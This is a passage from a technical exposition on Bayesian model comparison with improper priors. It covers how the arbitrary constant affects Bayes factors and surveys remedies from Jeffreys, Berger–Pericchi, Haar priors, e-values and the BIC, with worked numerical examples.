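Dawid called posterior model probabilities the "real need". The single improper weighting over all the models, described earlier, usually gives these probabilities, but it does not give prior model probabilities or Bayes factors.

In the running example, θ = 0 has weight 1 and every unit interval of θ has weight k, where k is the product of c and the prior odds from the previous section. The posterior probability of the null is then 1 / (1 + 11.4k), which is 0.081 if k = 1.

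The previous section left open whether such a weighting gives the null any prior probability. Conditional on θ lying between −R and R, the null has prior probability 1 / (1 + 2Rk). With k = 1 this is 0.33 for R = 1, 0.048 for R = 10 and 0.0005 for R = 1,000, while the posterior probability is 0.081 in all three cases. The prior probability tends to zero along every sequence of intervals that fills the line, unlike in the sign example, where the limit depends on the sequence. One could therefore say that the prior probability is zero, which would again raise Villa and Walker's charge of incoherence. The same answer applies, because the probability is positive for every finite R.

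Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018), in *Statistics with improper posteriors*, study this weighting with k = 1. Multiplying the whole prior by a constant doesn't change the result, so in that sense the arbitrary constant no longer matters. The result still depends on the unit of measurement, as it did under Robert's rule. They remove this dependence by giving the null a weight of σ, the standard deviation of the measurement, so that the result depends only on z. However, they say that whether such a prior is suitable has to be decided in each concrete problem.

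They also insist that the prior must not change when the experimenter decides to repeat the measurement. Lindley's 1957 disagreement between p-values and posterior probabilities then reappears as the sample grows. They write that the null's probability tends to 1 for every fixed sample mean, but this is true only for a mean of exactly zero. For other data, the probability tends to 1 only if z stays fixed as the sample grows.

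The arithmetic supports O'Hagan's objection that Dawid had only evaded the problem, because k is the ratio c1/c0 when both models have a single weighting. But Dawid's version meets Lindley's objection, because it never claims that a model has a prior probability. As the previous section explained, k only compares the weight of θ = 0 with the weight of an interval of values. Both weights are finite, so the comparison is legitimate even by Lindley's rules. However, Dawid's proposal gives no reason to prefer one value of k to another.

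Andrew Gelman and Xiao-Li Meng gave a similar diagnosis in the discussion. They said the Bayes factor fails to exist because nobody has specified a joint density, "proper or improper", for the model indicator and the parameters within each model. On this view, a prior may be improper as long as a joint density links the models. Some remedies supply that link temporarily, and others define a new quantity that is no longer a ratio of probabilities. Gelman and Meng put the fractional Bayes factor in the second group, even when the priors are proper. They usually prefer to work within one larger continuous model.

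Their diagnosis needs a small correction, which Dawid's version already contains. An improper joint density restores the posterior odds but not the Bayes factor, because the Bayes factor is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, and there are no finite prior odds when one model has infinite mass. With proper priors, the Bayes factor exists even if nobody has assigned probabilities to the models, but the posterior odds do not. An analyst who follows Dawid should therefore report the posterior odds together with the chosen k, and should not present any number as the evidence from the data alone.

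### Stating the odds after some of the data

O'Hagan had a second and better reply to Lindley. The analyst can set aside a training sample with just enough observations to make the prior under each model proper. Each model then has an ordinary probability distribution for its parameters, so Lindley's objection no longer applies and the odds between the models can have a definite value. The analyst states those odds using both the training data and any earlier knowledge, and the remaining data update them through a well-defined Bayes factor.

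O'Hagan admitted that these odds would be hard to specify. They depend on which observations the analyst sets aside, and they must be such that every choice leads to the same final answer. The running example shows how tight this requirement is. One observation y is enough to make the flat prior proper. If the joint weighting has a given k, the odds for model 1 after that observation must be

k √(2π) exp(y²/2).

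If the scientist says that a first observation of 1 would leave the two models equally probable, that answer alone sets k to 0.24 and determines the odds after every other possible first observation. The overall sample mean is 0.5 throughout the table.

| First observation | Odds for model 1 the scientist must state after it | Bayes factor from the other 24 | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 4.55 | 2.76 |
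| 1 | 1.00 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| 2 | 4.48 | 0.62 | 2.76 |

A scientist who instead declared even odds after any first observation would end with odds of 4.55 or 0.62 for the same 25 measurements, depending on which measurement came first. Few people could produce the middle column by intuition, and anyone who does has also chosen k. This reply therefore leads back to Dawid's joint weighting, but through a judgement about observations, which scientists may find easier than judging a density.

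O'Hagan also mentioned the option of defying Lindley's logic by asserting prior odds, such as 1, and assuming that the training data would have given evidence in proportion to their size. This raises the fractional Bayes factor to the power 1/(1 − b), where b is the fraction used for the priors. In the sign example the factor increases from 71 to 85, but the flat posterior gives 160, so the conflict Lindley pointed out remains.

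### Improper priors as families of conditional probabilities

Lindley's first two steps come from a theory by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. Andrey Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms, the standard foundation of probability, set the total probability to 1. Rényi's 1955 axioms start instead from conditional probabilities. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (Lindqvist and Taraldsen, 2017) quotes Rényi's remark that the theory covers cases where "ordinary probabilities are not defined at all". Rényi credited the idea to Kolmogorov, who never published it.

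In this theory, the flat prior on the line is the collection of uniform distributions on all sets of finite length. *Conditional probability and improper priors* accepts that improper priors can be limits of proper ones, but "strongly disagree[s]" with the claim, often made by someone in the audience at talks, that they are only limits and need no theory.

The interpretation of improper priors in *Conditional probability and improper priors* (2020) explains why two separate flat priors are not enough for a model comparison. Each prior provides conditional probabilities only within its own model, so neither provides probabilities conditional on a set that contains values from both models, such as "θ = 0, or θ between 0 and 1". The constant c1/c0 is the missing information. Rescaling the whole joint weighting leaves all conditional probabilities unchanged, but rescaling one model's part changes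 those that involve both models.

Lindley based his 1965 textbook on Rényi's axioms but retracted the idea in 1973, writing that "impropriety must go", according to *Improper posteriors are not improper* (Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist, 2017). He changed his mind because of paradoxes found by Mervyn Stone and Dawid, and later by both with James Zidek.

One of these paradoxes concerns two independent exponential waiting times X and Y with rates θφ and φ. The parameter of interest is θ, and the distribution of the ratio Z = Y/X depends only on θ. Suppose φ has a flat prior, θ is either 1 or 3 with equal weights, and the observed ratio is 1. Someone who uses only the ratio gets probability 0.57 for θ = 1. Someone who uses both waiting times and integrates out φ gets 0.73, even though this answer also depends on the data only through the ratio.

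Taraldsen and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the formal manipulation. The calculation that gives 0.57 is conditional on the ratio and φ, and the one that gives 0.73 is conditional on both waiting times. With proper priors, one could drop the extra condition whenever it doesn't change the answer, but this can fail with an improper prior. Lindqvist and Taraldsen add that the equal weights on θ are not its prior probabilities. Because the prior on φ has infinite mass, so does each value of θ, and the weights only describe θ conditional on φ.

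Prior model probabilities can be misread in the same way. Writing "½ × flat prior" for model 1 gives the model infinite mass, not probability ½. The ½ is only a factor in a product with c, which is why changing both in the previous section left every result the same as long as their product stayed fixed.

Lindqvist and Taraldsen point out that if the total mass is infinite, the model indicator, which equals 0 under model 0 and 1 under model 1, must have infinite mass on at least one of its two values. Their version of the theory does not allow conditioning on such a quantity, so "the prior given model 1" is undefined as a conditional distribution. It still allows conditioning on the data if the marginal density of the data is finite. This gives proper posterior probabilities for the models and provides a formal foundation for Dawid's position.

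The 2018 paper by Taraldsen and colleagues extends the theory so that one can condition on any quantity, including a model indicator. Each conditional distribution is fixed only up to its own constant. One can therefore derive the two models' priors from a joint weighting, but can't recover the joint weighting from them, because the ratio of the constants is lost. As they describe it, John Hartigan's theory of improper priors goes further and treats the marginal distribution as undetermined by the joint one. Applied to models, this would let the analyst set the prior odds to 1 or any other value, as long as the priors within the models were adjusted to compensate. Taraldsen and colleagues disagree and hold that the marginal is determined, but infinite.

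All of this relies on Dawid's condition that the posterior be proper. Taraldsen and colleagues also consider the sign of a normal mean θ when there is one observation x and the standard deviation σ is unknown, with prior 1/σ. The posterior density of θ is then proportional to 1/|θ − x|, which has infinite mass both near x and far from it, so both signs have infinite posterior mass. They suggest restricting θ to between −m and m, cutting out a small gap around x, and letting the gap shrink to zero. If x is positive, the probability that the mean is negative then tends to zero, so a single observation determines the sign.

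The limit depends on how m grows relative to the gap. If the gap stays fixed while m grows, the probability that the mean is negative tends to 1/2. If m grows as 1/gap², that probability tends to 1/3. Lindley's objection to prior probabilities therefore also applies to posterior probabilities, and no choice of k can remove it.

### Finitely additive probabilities

Bruno de Finetti instead allowed probabilities to be finitely additive, meaning that the total is still 1 but probabilities have to add up only over finitely many disjoint events. A "uniform" distribution on the whole line can then give probability 0 to every bounded interval and still have total probability 1. *Improper versus finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2021) contrasts this with improper priors, which keep countable additivity but give up the total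 of 1.

Under this reading, "θ is positive" can have a probability, but flatness, meaning indifference to shifts, allows any value from 0 to 1. Moving the boundary from 0 to 100 does not change the probability, since the interval between them has probability 0. Requiring symmetry about zero would fix it at ½. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié give a similar example with whole numbers. Under the uniform distributions on 0, 1, …, n, the probability of an even number tends to ½ as n grows. If the sets instead add even numbers much faster than odd ones, while still eventually including every number, this probability tends to 1.

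They also prove that the two readings have no direct connection. For any improper prior and any sequence of proper distributions whose probability escapes from every bounded set, there is another sequence that converges to that prior and has the same finitely additive limits as the first. This second sequence puts a vanishing share of its probability in the middle, with the shape the improper prior requires. Earlier writers, including Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, had suggested a link through such limits. If there is none, a flat prior cannot be the source of a finitely additive probability for a model.

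The earlier example with wide normal priors puts probability ½ on θ = 0 and spreads the other ½ as N(0, K). As K → ∞, the limit as an improper prior is only the point mass at zero, as Bioche and Druilhet showed. The finitely additive limit keeps the other ½ but assigns none of it to any bounded interval. Model 1 then has probability ½ and a uniform distribution, the combination Lindley called incoherent.

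Under model 1, the sample mean is also beyond every bounded interval with probability 1, so the probability that it falls between 0.45 and 0.55 is zero, whereas under model 0 it is positive. Observing a mean of 0.5, to one decimal place, therefore makes the null certain, as does any other value that could be recorded. The finitely additive reading keeps the model's prior probability but makes the data useless for comparing the models, which is Bartlett's "silly answer" again.

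It also breaks a rule that most people expect probabilities to obey, the law of conditional expectations. The null has probability ½ before the data, yet every possible sample mean would raise that probability to 1. *Remarks on Improper “Ignorance” Priors*, a set of lecture notes, lists this kind of failure as a caveat for computing with improper priors. Someone with these beliefs would sell for ½ a ticket that pays 1 if the null is true, knowing that they would value it at 1 after any measurement.

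Improper priors cause less trouble in estimation than in testing. If θ has a uniform finitely additive prior and no point mass, every bounded range of sample means has probability zero, so the elementary definition of conditional probability gives 0/0 and the statistician has to choose a posterior. Heath and Sudderth (1989), in *Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors*, give conditions under which the usual posterior from an improper prior is coherent, and apply them to translation models, which include the normal model with unknown mean. They also construct a finitely additive prior for which no posterior exists.

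## When both models can share the same constant

The running example has treated the variance of the observations as known. In most real tests it is unknown, so both models contain a standard deviation σ that is not being tested. If both models give σ the same improper prior, with the same constant, the constant cancels from the Bayes factor. This is the most widely accepted use of improper priors in testing. It still requires a proper prior for the tested parameter and a reason to use the same constant in both models.

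### Jeffreys's test of a normal mean

Suppose the 25 observations have mean 0.5 and sample standard deviation 1, and σ is unknown. The usual statistic is t = √25 × 0.5 / 1 = 2.5, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. Jeffreys measured the effect in standard deviations, δ = θ/σ. He gave σ the prior c/σ in both models and δ a proper prior h(δ) in model 1:

m0(x) = ∫ p(x | θ = 0, σ) (c/σ) dσ

m1(x) = ∫∫ p(x | θ = δσ, σ) h(δ) (c/σ) dδ dσ

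The constant c cancels. So does the unit of measurement, because 1/σ keeps its form when the unit changes and δ has no unit.

The prior h has to be proper, because a flat h would introduce a second constant that model 0 lacks. According to Berger and Pericchi, Jeffreys wanted the prior for the mean to be centred at zero, be symmetric, have a spread proportional to σ, and have no moments, which means its tails are too heavy for a mean or variance to exist. The simplest distribution with these properties is the Cauchy, with h(δ) = 1 / (π(1 + δ²)).

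When σ is unknown, we cannot tell from a single observation x whether the mean is large compared with σ. If h is symmetric, x has the same marginal likelihood under both models, c / (2|x|), so it favours neither. If the prior favoured positive effects, any single positive observation would be evidence for model 1.

The heavy tails matter when t is large. If δ has an N(0, 1) prior instead, then

B10 = (n + 1)^(−1/2) × [(1 + t²/(n − 1)) / (1 + t²/((n − 1)(n + 1)))]^(n/2),

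which approaches (n + 1)^((n − 1)/2) as t grows, and not infinity. With two observations the limit is √3. Readings of 10.00 and 10.01, for which t is about 2,000, could therefore never favour a nonzero mean by more than 1.73 to 1. Jeffreys rejected normal priors for essentially this reason. Under the Cauchy prior B10 grows without limit from two observations onwards. With 25 observations the normal prior's limit is about 10¹⁷, so the choice of tail is a small-sample matter.

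None of the four properties says how many standard deviations wide the Cauchy should be. Jeffreys used a scale of 1, which gives probability ½ to effects larger than one standard deviation in either direction. For t = 2.5 and n = 25, with prior odds of 1, the scale has this effect:

| Prior for δ | B10 | P(model 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 3.03 | 0.75 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | 2.27 | 0.69 |
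| Cauchy, scale 2 | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| Normal, variance 1 | 3.12 | 0.76 |

Berger and Pericchi admit that the solution "appears to be rather ad hoc" but consider it reasonable because σ is the only available yardstick that is not somebody's opinion. They add that other default methods either also amount to using some proper prior or correspond to no Bayesian analysis. This is a good argument for measuring the effect in units of σ, but not for setting the multiplier to 1, which is a convention.

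### Why the two constants may be equal

So far the two models have shared c only because Jeffreys wrote the priors that way. Another analyst could use c0/σ in model 0 and c1/σ in model 1, and setting c1 = 2c0 would double every Bayes factor in the table. Berger and Pericchi say that people commonly set the constants equal when two models have the same parameter space, but add that they "know of no formal way of justifying the practice" in general.

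They make an exception for models that share a group of transformations. Normal data stay normal when they are shifted and rescaled, though their mean and standard deviation change. Cauchy data likewise stay Cauchy, and the same is true of any other location-scale family, which is a set of distributions with one fixed shape and an unknown centre μ and spread σ. Such a group determines two natural weightings of the parameters, the left and right Haar measures. For location-scale families, the left one is 1/σ², which is also the prior from Jeffreys's general rule, and the right one is 1/σ.

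The key result comes from *Bayes Factors and Marginal Distributions in Invariant Situations* (Berger, Pericchi and Varshavsky, 1998). When models share a group structure, the marginal density of a "minimal" data set under the usual noninformative priors is often the same whatever the error distribution. For location-scale families, two different observations are a minimal set, and the proof is a change of variables.

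Let f be any probability density, so that one observation has density f((x − μ)/σ)/σ. With the prior c/σ, two observations have the marginal likelihood

m(x1, x2) = c ∫∫ (1/σ³) f((x1 − μ)/σ) f((x2 − μ)/σ) dμ dσ.

Replace μ and σ by u = (x1 − μ)/σ and v = (x2 − μ)/σ. Areas then change according to du dv = (|u − v|/σ²) dμ dσ. Since u − v = (x1 − x2)/σ, this is the same as

du dv = (|x1 − x2|/σ³) dμ dσ,

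which absorbs the factor 1/σ³ exactly and leaves

m(x1, x2) = (c / |x1 − x2|) ∫∫ f(u) f(v) du dv.

Because σ is positive, u − v must have the same sign as x1 − x2, so the integral covers only half of the (u, v) plane. Exchanging u and v turns one half into the other, and the two halves together have probability 1. The integral is therefore ½, and

m(x1, x2) = c / (2|x1 − x2|).

The result does not depend on the shape f. If the normal and Cauchy models have the same c, no pair of observations can favour either of them. If one constant is twice the other, every pair doubles the odds for the model with the larger constant. Either model can be shifted and rescaled to match any two points, so it is reasonable to require that two points favour neither model, which forces the constants to be equal.

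The result also removes a difficulty from the previous section, where declaring even odds after the first observation made the final odds depend on which observation came first. Here a scientist can declare even odds after any two observations, then update those odds with the rest using proper priors. The final odds are the same whichever two are chosen.

The left Haar prior does not have this property. Its density, 1/σ², leaves an extra factor of |u − v| inside the integral, so the result depends on the average distance between two draws from f. That distance is 1.13 for the standard normal, 1.5 for the Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back) and infinite for the Cauchy. For any two observations, the Bayes factor would be about 1.33 for the Laplace model over the normal, and infinite for the Cauchy model over either.

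Another reason to prefer 1/σ is that equal constants stay equal if someone redefines σ in one model as kσ, or μ as μ + bσ, because neither substitution changes the weighting dμ dσ/σ. The definition of σ already varies between models. In a normal distribution it is the standard deviation, but a Cauchy distribution has no standard deviation, and its σ is half the distance between the quartiles.

Berger and Pericchi apply the argument to a data set with a known centre, comparing normal, Laplace and Cauchy models. With equal prior probabilities, they get posterior probabilities of 0.18 for the normal, 0.48 for the Laplace and 0.34 for the Cauchy, all computed directly from the improper prior 1/σ.

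Jeffreys's test fits the same pattern. Once δ has a fixed distribution, rescaling the data leaves the form of both models unchanged, which is why a single observation favored neither model. Using the same prior c/σ in both models also answers much of Lindley's objection to prior model probabilities. Given that σ lies in any bounded range, the two models have the prior odds that the analyst stated, whereas with a flat prior on θ those odds changed with the range.

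The group argument does not determine the constant c in a flat prior on θ itself, as in the original running example. Adding a constant to every observation turns "the mean is exactly zero" into a different hypothesis, so the two models do not share the group of shifts.

### Common parameters that change their meaning

A parameter can have the same symbol in two models and mean different things. Berger and Pericchi give the example of predicting a car's fuel consumption. One model uses only the car's weight, with coefficient β1, and the other uses weight and engine size, with coefficients β1 and β2. Heavy cars tend to have large engines, so β1 in the first model includes part of the effect of engine size and will be larger than in the second. An expert might centre a prior for β1 at 0.8 in the first model and at 0.5 in the second. The residual standard deviation also changes, because the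 larger model leaves less variation unexplained.

The usual remedy, which goes back to Jeffreys, is to rewrite the larger model so that its extra parameters are orthogonal to the common ones. Two parameters are orthogonal if the Fisher information matrix has a zero in the entry for that pair, so that in large samples an error in one does not affect the estimate of the other. In the car example, this means replacing engine size with the part of it that weight does not predict. The coefficient of weight then describes the same overall trend in both models.

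If the prior for β1 is flat, the rewriting does not change the Bayes factor, provided the prior for β2 stays the same. This is because the rewriting replaces β1 by β1 plus a multiple of β2, and shifts do not change a flat prior. The objection applies most strongly to informative priors copied from one model to the other.

Berger and Pericchi prefer a criterion based on predictions. They regard models and priors as "convenient abstractions" and call two priors calibrated if they lead to similar predictions for a small imaginary sample. The 1/σ result meets this criterion exactly, since the predictions for a minimal sample are identical. Slides from a CBMS (2012) lecture course on model uncertainty likewise treat an invariant structure as the rigorous criterion, and describe sharing a prior more generally as common but less justifiable.

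Robert goes further and holds that equal constants have no formal validation. This is correct if "formal" means derived from the rules of probability. Requiring a minimal sample to favor neither model is an extra condition, and someone who rejects it can keep c1 = 2c0 without contradicting Bayes's theorem. But this condition is much weaker than an opinion about θ, and it applies to any units and any data.

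### A test without a shared group

*Objective Bayes testing of Poisson versus inflated Poisson models* (Bayarri, Berger and Datta, 2008) treats a case where the group argument cannot be used. Model 0 is the Poisson distribution for counts, with mean λ. Model 1 is the zero-inflated Poisson, in which a count is automatically zero with probability p and otherwise comes from a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Such counts might be the number of defects per item from a factory that usually makes flawless items but occasionally slips out of adjustment.

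Both models contain λ, but an excess of zeros lowers the estimate of λ in model 0, while in model 1 p can account for those zeros. Bayarri and her coauthors therefore replace p by p*, the total probability of a zero from either source. λ then describes only the sizes of the positive counts, and λ and p* are orthogonal. Following Jeffreys's recipe, they use the Jeffreys prior for λ and a proper uniform prior for p* given λ, which is equivalent to a uniform prior for p between 0 and 1.

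The recipe gives two possible priors for λ here. The Jeffreys prior is 1/√λ in the Poisson model and k(λ)/√λ in the inflated one, where k(λ) rises from 0.71 to 1. The analyst has to use the same one in both models, and Bayarri and colleagues know of no reason to prefer either. They use 1/√λ because it is simpler and the choice changes the Bayes factor by at most a factor of √2.

They analyse two data sets. For urinary tract infections in 98 men with HIV, B10 is 223 and the inflated model has probability 0.995. For monthly counts of international terrorist incidents in the United States from 1968 to 1974, B10 is 0.28 and the inflated model has probability 0.22. This low probability is consistent with the number of zeros, since 38 of the 75 months had no incidents and a Poisson distribution with the same mean, 0.693, would produce 37.5 on average.

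Without the group structure, cancelling the constant does not guarantee a usable Bayes factor, as small samples show. A single positive count gives B10 = ½ whatever its size, because under the uniform prior, the average probability that a count is not an automatic zero is ½. This seems fair, since a positive count is some evidence against extra zeros. But a single zero gives B10 = ∞. When every count is zero, the inflated model can explain the data through p alone, so its likelihood does not fall to zero as λ increases, and the improper prior on λ makes its marginal likelihood infinite. The Poisson marginal likelihood stays finite, so the Bayes factor is infinite however many counts there are. Bayarri and colleagues use a proper prior for λ in that case.

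### Priors whose mass grows at the same rate

Strachan and van Dijk (2014), in *Divergent Priors and Well Behaved Bayes Factors*, argue that two models can share a constant without having a parameter that means the same thing in both. They look at how fast the mass of an improper prior grows as its range widens. In a model with n parameters, a flat prior has mass proportional to dⁿ within distance d of the origin. If two models have different n, the ratio of their masses goes to zero or infinity as d grows, which is Bartlett's result that a model with a very wide prior is always rejected. If the masses grow at the same rate, the ratio stays finite.

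Their main example is the shrinkage prior associated with Charles Stein, which is proportional to 1/‖θ‖^(n−2), where ‖θ‖ is the length of the n-dimensional parameter vector. Its mass within distance d of the origin is ϖₙd²/2, where ϖₙ = 2π^(n/2)/Γ(n/2) is the surface area of the unit sphere in n dimensions. The factor d² cancels between models of any size, leaving a known ratio of two surface areas in the Bayes factor. In effect, the length of the vector is the common parameter.

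This shows that a finite ratio is possible, but it does not justify the particular value. For example, one model might predict fuel consumption from weight alone and another from engine size alone, each with a flat prior on its single coefficient. The masses grow at the same rate, and Strachan and van Dijk would set the ratio of the masses to 1. The Bayes factor would still depend on the units of weight and engine size, as it does with Stata's flat priors.

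The prior 1/σ, by contrast, has mass 2 ln R between 1/R and R, and stretching the range a thousandfold at both ends adds only 2 ln 1,000. As R grows, the ratio of the stretched to the unstretched mass tends to 1, so a fixed change of unit cannot affect the comparison. This also shows why 1/σ works as a shared prior and a flat prior on a coefficient generally does not.

Strachan and van Dijk describe their Bayes factors as "able to be calculated" but not well defined, because the surface area ϖₙ does not keep increasing with n. They put its peak at around nine parameters, but the formula gives seven, where the area is 33.1. At 20 parameters it has fallen to 0.52. Since a larger prior mass lowers a model's marginal likelihood, this term favours a model with 20 parameters over one with seven by a factor of 64, reversing the usual penalty for complexity. The shrinkage prior also behaves oddly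 for a single parameter, where it is proportional to |θ| and so gives more weight to values further from zero. The approach does not work for a point null such as θ = 0, because model 0 has no vector whose length could be shared.

The Jeffreys prior for a regression with unknown variances fails for another reason. Its mass diverges as the standard deviations become small relative to the other parameters. The rate of divergence depends on the number of coefficients, so the infinite parts do not cancel.

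In a simulation in the working paper of the same title, Strachan and van Dijk (2011) generated pairs of time series from a known model and compared that model with three alternatives under flat, shrinkage and Jeffreys priors. The true model always ranked first under the flat prior, with the ratio of constants set to 1, but always ranked below the two models with richer dynamics under the shrinkage and Jeffreys priors. In one setting, the results under the shrinkage prior favored a model that could not have produced the data, by about 150 on what must be a logarithmic scale, since the reported values are negative.

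Strachan and van Dijk recommend against using these priors as they stand. They suggest keeping the shape of each prior but restricting it to a large sphere, and choosing the relative sizes of the spheres so that the ratio of masses penalises extra parameters sensibly. The analyst then chooses the penalty, which plays the same role as the ratio of constants.

### The average Bayes factor when the null is true

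Recent work on e-values gives equal constants a justification outside Bayesian statistics. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. It interprets the e-value as the payoff from staking 1 on a game that is at best fair if the null is true. Under the null, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, so a test that rejects the null at 20 or more has a type I error rate of at most 5%.

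When model 0 has no free parameter, the average of B10 under the null is

∫ (m1(x)/m0(x)) m0(x) dx = ∫ m1(x) dx,

the total mass of model 1's marginal density. With a proper prior it is 1. With a flat prior on θ it is infinite for every positive c, so in the original running example no value of the constant turns the flat-prior Bayes factor into an e-value.

In Jeffreys's test m0 also has infinite mass, so this calculation fails. But B10 depends on the data only through t, whose distribution under the null does not involve σ. With equal constants, B10 is the ratio of the densities of t under the two models, so its average under the null is 1 for every σ. Otherwise the average is c1/c0, so the bet is fair only when the constants are equal.

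Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes*, proves a general version for regressions with normal errors, in which each unit may have several outcomes. With the right Haar prior on the untested parameters and a proper normal prior on the standardised effects, B10 averages exactly 1 under the null. If the regression has untested coefficients, the prior from Jeffreys's general rule gives an average above 1, so the resulting Bayes factor is not an e-value. With the right Haar prior, the analyst can also monitor B10 continuously as data arrive, because the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5% if the null is true.

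Bon and Robert (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, comment on an earlier paper that connected e-values with right Haar priors. They call the impropriety of Haar priors "a major hindrance" in testing, but think the approach gives a "stronger justification" than the 1998 group argument for using an identical measure on the untested parameters of every model. This is a concession from Robert, who had earlier complained about the lack of formal validation.

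The e-value criterion does not determine the prior on the effect, because every proper prior h satisfies it. Cauchy scales of 0.5, 1 and 2 all give valid e-values, which are 3.03, 2.27 and 1.34 for the same data. All three are far below 20, although the p-value of 0.02 would reject the null at the 5% level. The definition only requires the average to be at most 1, so a ratio c1/c0 below 1 also satisfies it, as does an e-value that always equals 1. For this reason, Chugg and colleagues warn that a small e-value is not in general evidence for the null.

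### Several outcomes and more than one group

With a single outcome per unit, the relevant group is clear, but Lindon shows that it is not when each unit has several outcomes with an unknown covariance matrix. The group could include all invertible linear transformations of the outcomes, or only the triangular ones, which replace each outcome with a multiple of itself plus a combination of the earlier outcomes in the list. Each group has its own right Haar prior for the covariance matrix. Both priors give Bayes factors that average exactly 1 under the null, but the factors differ, and the triangular one depends on the order in which the analyst lists the outcomes.

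Suppose a second outcome is available for the 25 units of the running example, with sample mean 0, sample standard deviation 1 and no correlation with the first. Model 0 says that both means are zero, and model 1 gives the standardised means independent N(0, 1) priors. Lindon's formulas then give:

| Group behind the shared prior | B10 |
|---|---|
| All linear transformations | 0.61 |
| Triangular, outcome with mean 0.5 first | 0.68 |
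| Triangular, outcome with mean 0 first | 0.55 |

The difference is small here and grows with the effect size. If the first mean were 2 instead of 0.5, the two triangular orders would differ by a factor of 4.5.

The constant cancels in all three rows of the table, so the choice between them must depend on other considerations. Lindon prefers the full group because its answer does not depend on the order or coordinates used for the outcomes. In favour of the triangular factors, the logarithm of the Bayes factor is larger on average when model 1 is true, though the difference stays bounded as the sample grows.

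## Fixing the constant with an imagined data set

A constant shared by both models cancels from the Bayes factor, but the c in a flat prior for θ remains because it has no counterpart in model 0. Jeffreys replaced the flat prior with a proper one. An analyst can also keep the flat prior and choose c by deciding what the Bayes factor should be for some imagined data. Spitzner (2014), in *Neutral-data comparisons defining a spectrum between Bayes factors and the Schwarz criterion*, notes that this idea is often traced to the statistician I. J. Good, who called it the "device of imaginary results" in 1950.

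The algebra is simple because B10 is proportional to c for every data set. Write R(x) for the Bayes factor computed with c = 1. If the analyst decides that B10 should equal v for the imagined data x0, then for the real data x

B10(x) = v × R(x) / R(x0),

and c has gone. The scientist in an earlier section who thought that a first observation of 1 would leave the models equally probable was doing this by personal judgement. The methods below do it by rule.

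### The smallest experiment

The best-known rule comes from Spiegelhalter and Smith (1982), who developed it for linear models and then extended it to tables of counts. O'Hagan sets out the steps:

1. Imagine the smallest experiment that would give a proper posterior under both models.
2. Give it the result that most favours the simpler model.
3. Set the Bayes factor for that result to 1, on the grounds that such a small experiment can support the simpler model only very slightly.

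In the running example one observation is enough. For a single observation x0 the flat prior gives B10 = c √(2π) exp(x0²/2), which is smallest at x0 = 0. Setting c √(2π) to 1 gives c = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, and for the 25 real observations

B10 = exp(z²/2) / √n = 22.8 / 5 = 4.55.

With prior odds of 1, model 1 has posterior probability 0.82. If the real sample mean had been 0, B10 would have been 0.2 and model 0 would have had posterior probability 0.83.

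The rule also stops the result in this example from depending on the units. If the observations are lengths with standard deviation σ, the same steps give c = 1/(σ√(2π)), which is 0.40 per metre or 0.0040 per centimetre. The analysts who got 11.4 and 1,141 from a "density of 1" would now both get 4.55.

### The constant inside the Schwarz criterion

The BIC, also called the Schwarz criterion, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, gave the same value of 4.55. The values agree because the methods are related. Smith and Spiegelhalter (1980) had already found a close relationship between the BIC and their Bayes factor for linear models, and Raftery (1986) noted that the 1982 method for tables of counts also approaches the BIC in large samples.

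The BIC implies a choice of constant, even though Kass and Raftery describe it as a rough approximation that does not require evaluating a prior distribution. In the running example it gives the same Bayes factor as a flat prior with c = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, the value that Spiegelhalter and Smith's rule produces.

Kass and Wasserman interpret this number, 0.40, as the density at zero of a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, which carries as much information about θ as one observation. They call such a prior reasonable and regard the BIC as a well-motivated procedure for large samples. The constant depends on the shape of the prior as well as its width. A Cauchy prior with scale 1 has a density of 0.32 at zero, so using it would add a constant to the BIC and lower B10 from 4.55 to 3.63.

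The exact Bayes factor under the N(0, 1) prior is 3.96, lower than the BIC value because the prior density is lower at the estimate of 0.5 than at zero. The gap widens as the estimate moves away from zero. If the sample mean were 2, the BIC would exceed the exact value by a factor of 7, but both would favour model 1 by more than 10²⁰ to 1, so the error would not matter. Berger and Pericchi consider this defence of the BIC clever but warn against relying on it, because with moderate amounts of data the Bayes factor is often inconclusive, and it is then unclear whether the approximation is good. The warning matters little in the running example, where B10 is close to 1 when z is about 1.8, and there the BIC and the exact value differ by less than 10%. It matters more in models where the sample size is hard to define, which are discussed below.

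### A notional sample size

In the discussion of O'Hagan's paper, David Cox recalled a "very tentative" proposal that he and David Hinkley had published in 1978. They subtracted a penalty from the log-likelihood ratio that depends on the number of extra parameters and on ln(n/n0), where n0 is a notional sample size. Their idea was that two models should have the same prior probability over sets of parameter values that lead to similar predictions. With the BIC's weight of ½ per parameter, the running example becomes

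B10 = exp(z²/2) × √(n0/n),

so n0 is another way of writing the constant, with c = √(n0/2π).

| n0 | c | B10 | P(model 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 4.55 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.44 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 10.2 | 0.91 |
| 6.28 | 1 | 11.4 | 0.92 |

O'Hagan replied that people may sometimes have real intuition about n0, but that in general its definition is "rather abstract". Here, though, n0 can be read concretely as the number of observations, averaging exactly zero, that would leave the two models equally probable.

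Spiegelhalter and Smith's rule does not always lead to n0 = 1. Suppose σ is unknown. One observation cannot determine both θ and σ, so the smallest experiment has two. Let both models have the prior 1/σ, and give the effect δ = θ/σ a flat prior with density c. The imagined results that most favour model 0 are pairs that lie symmetrically around zero, such as −1 and 1, for which B10 = c√π. Setting this to 1 gives c = 0.56. For 25 observations with t = 2.5,

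B10 = √(2/n) × (1 + t²/(n − 1))^(n/2) = 5.1.

The BIC has √(1/n) in place of √(2/n) and gives 3.6. The rule sets n0 = 2 because the smallest experiment now needs two observations, although the question about the mean has not changed.
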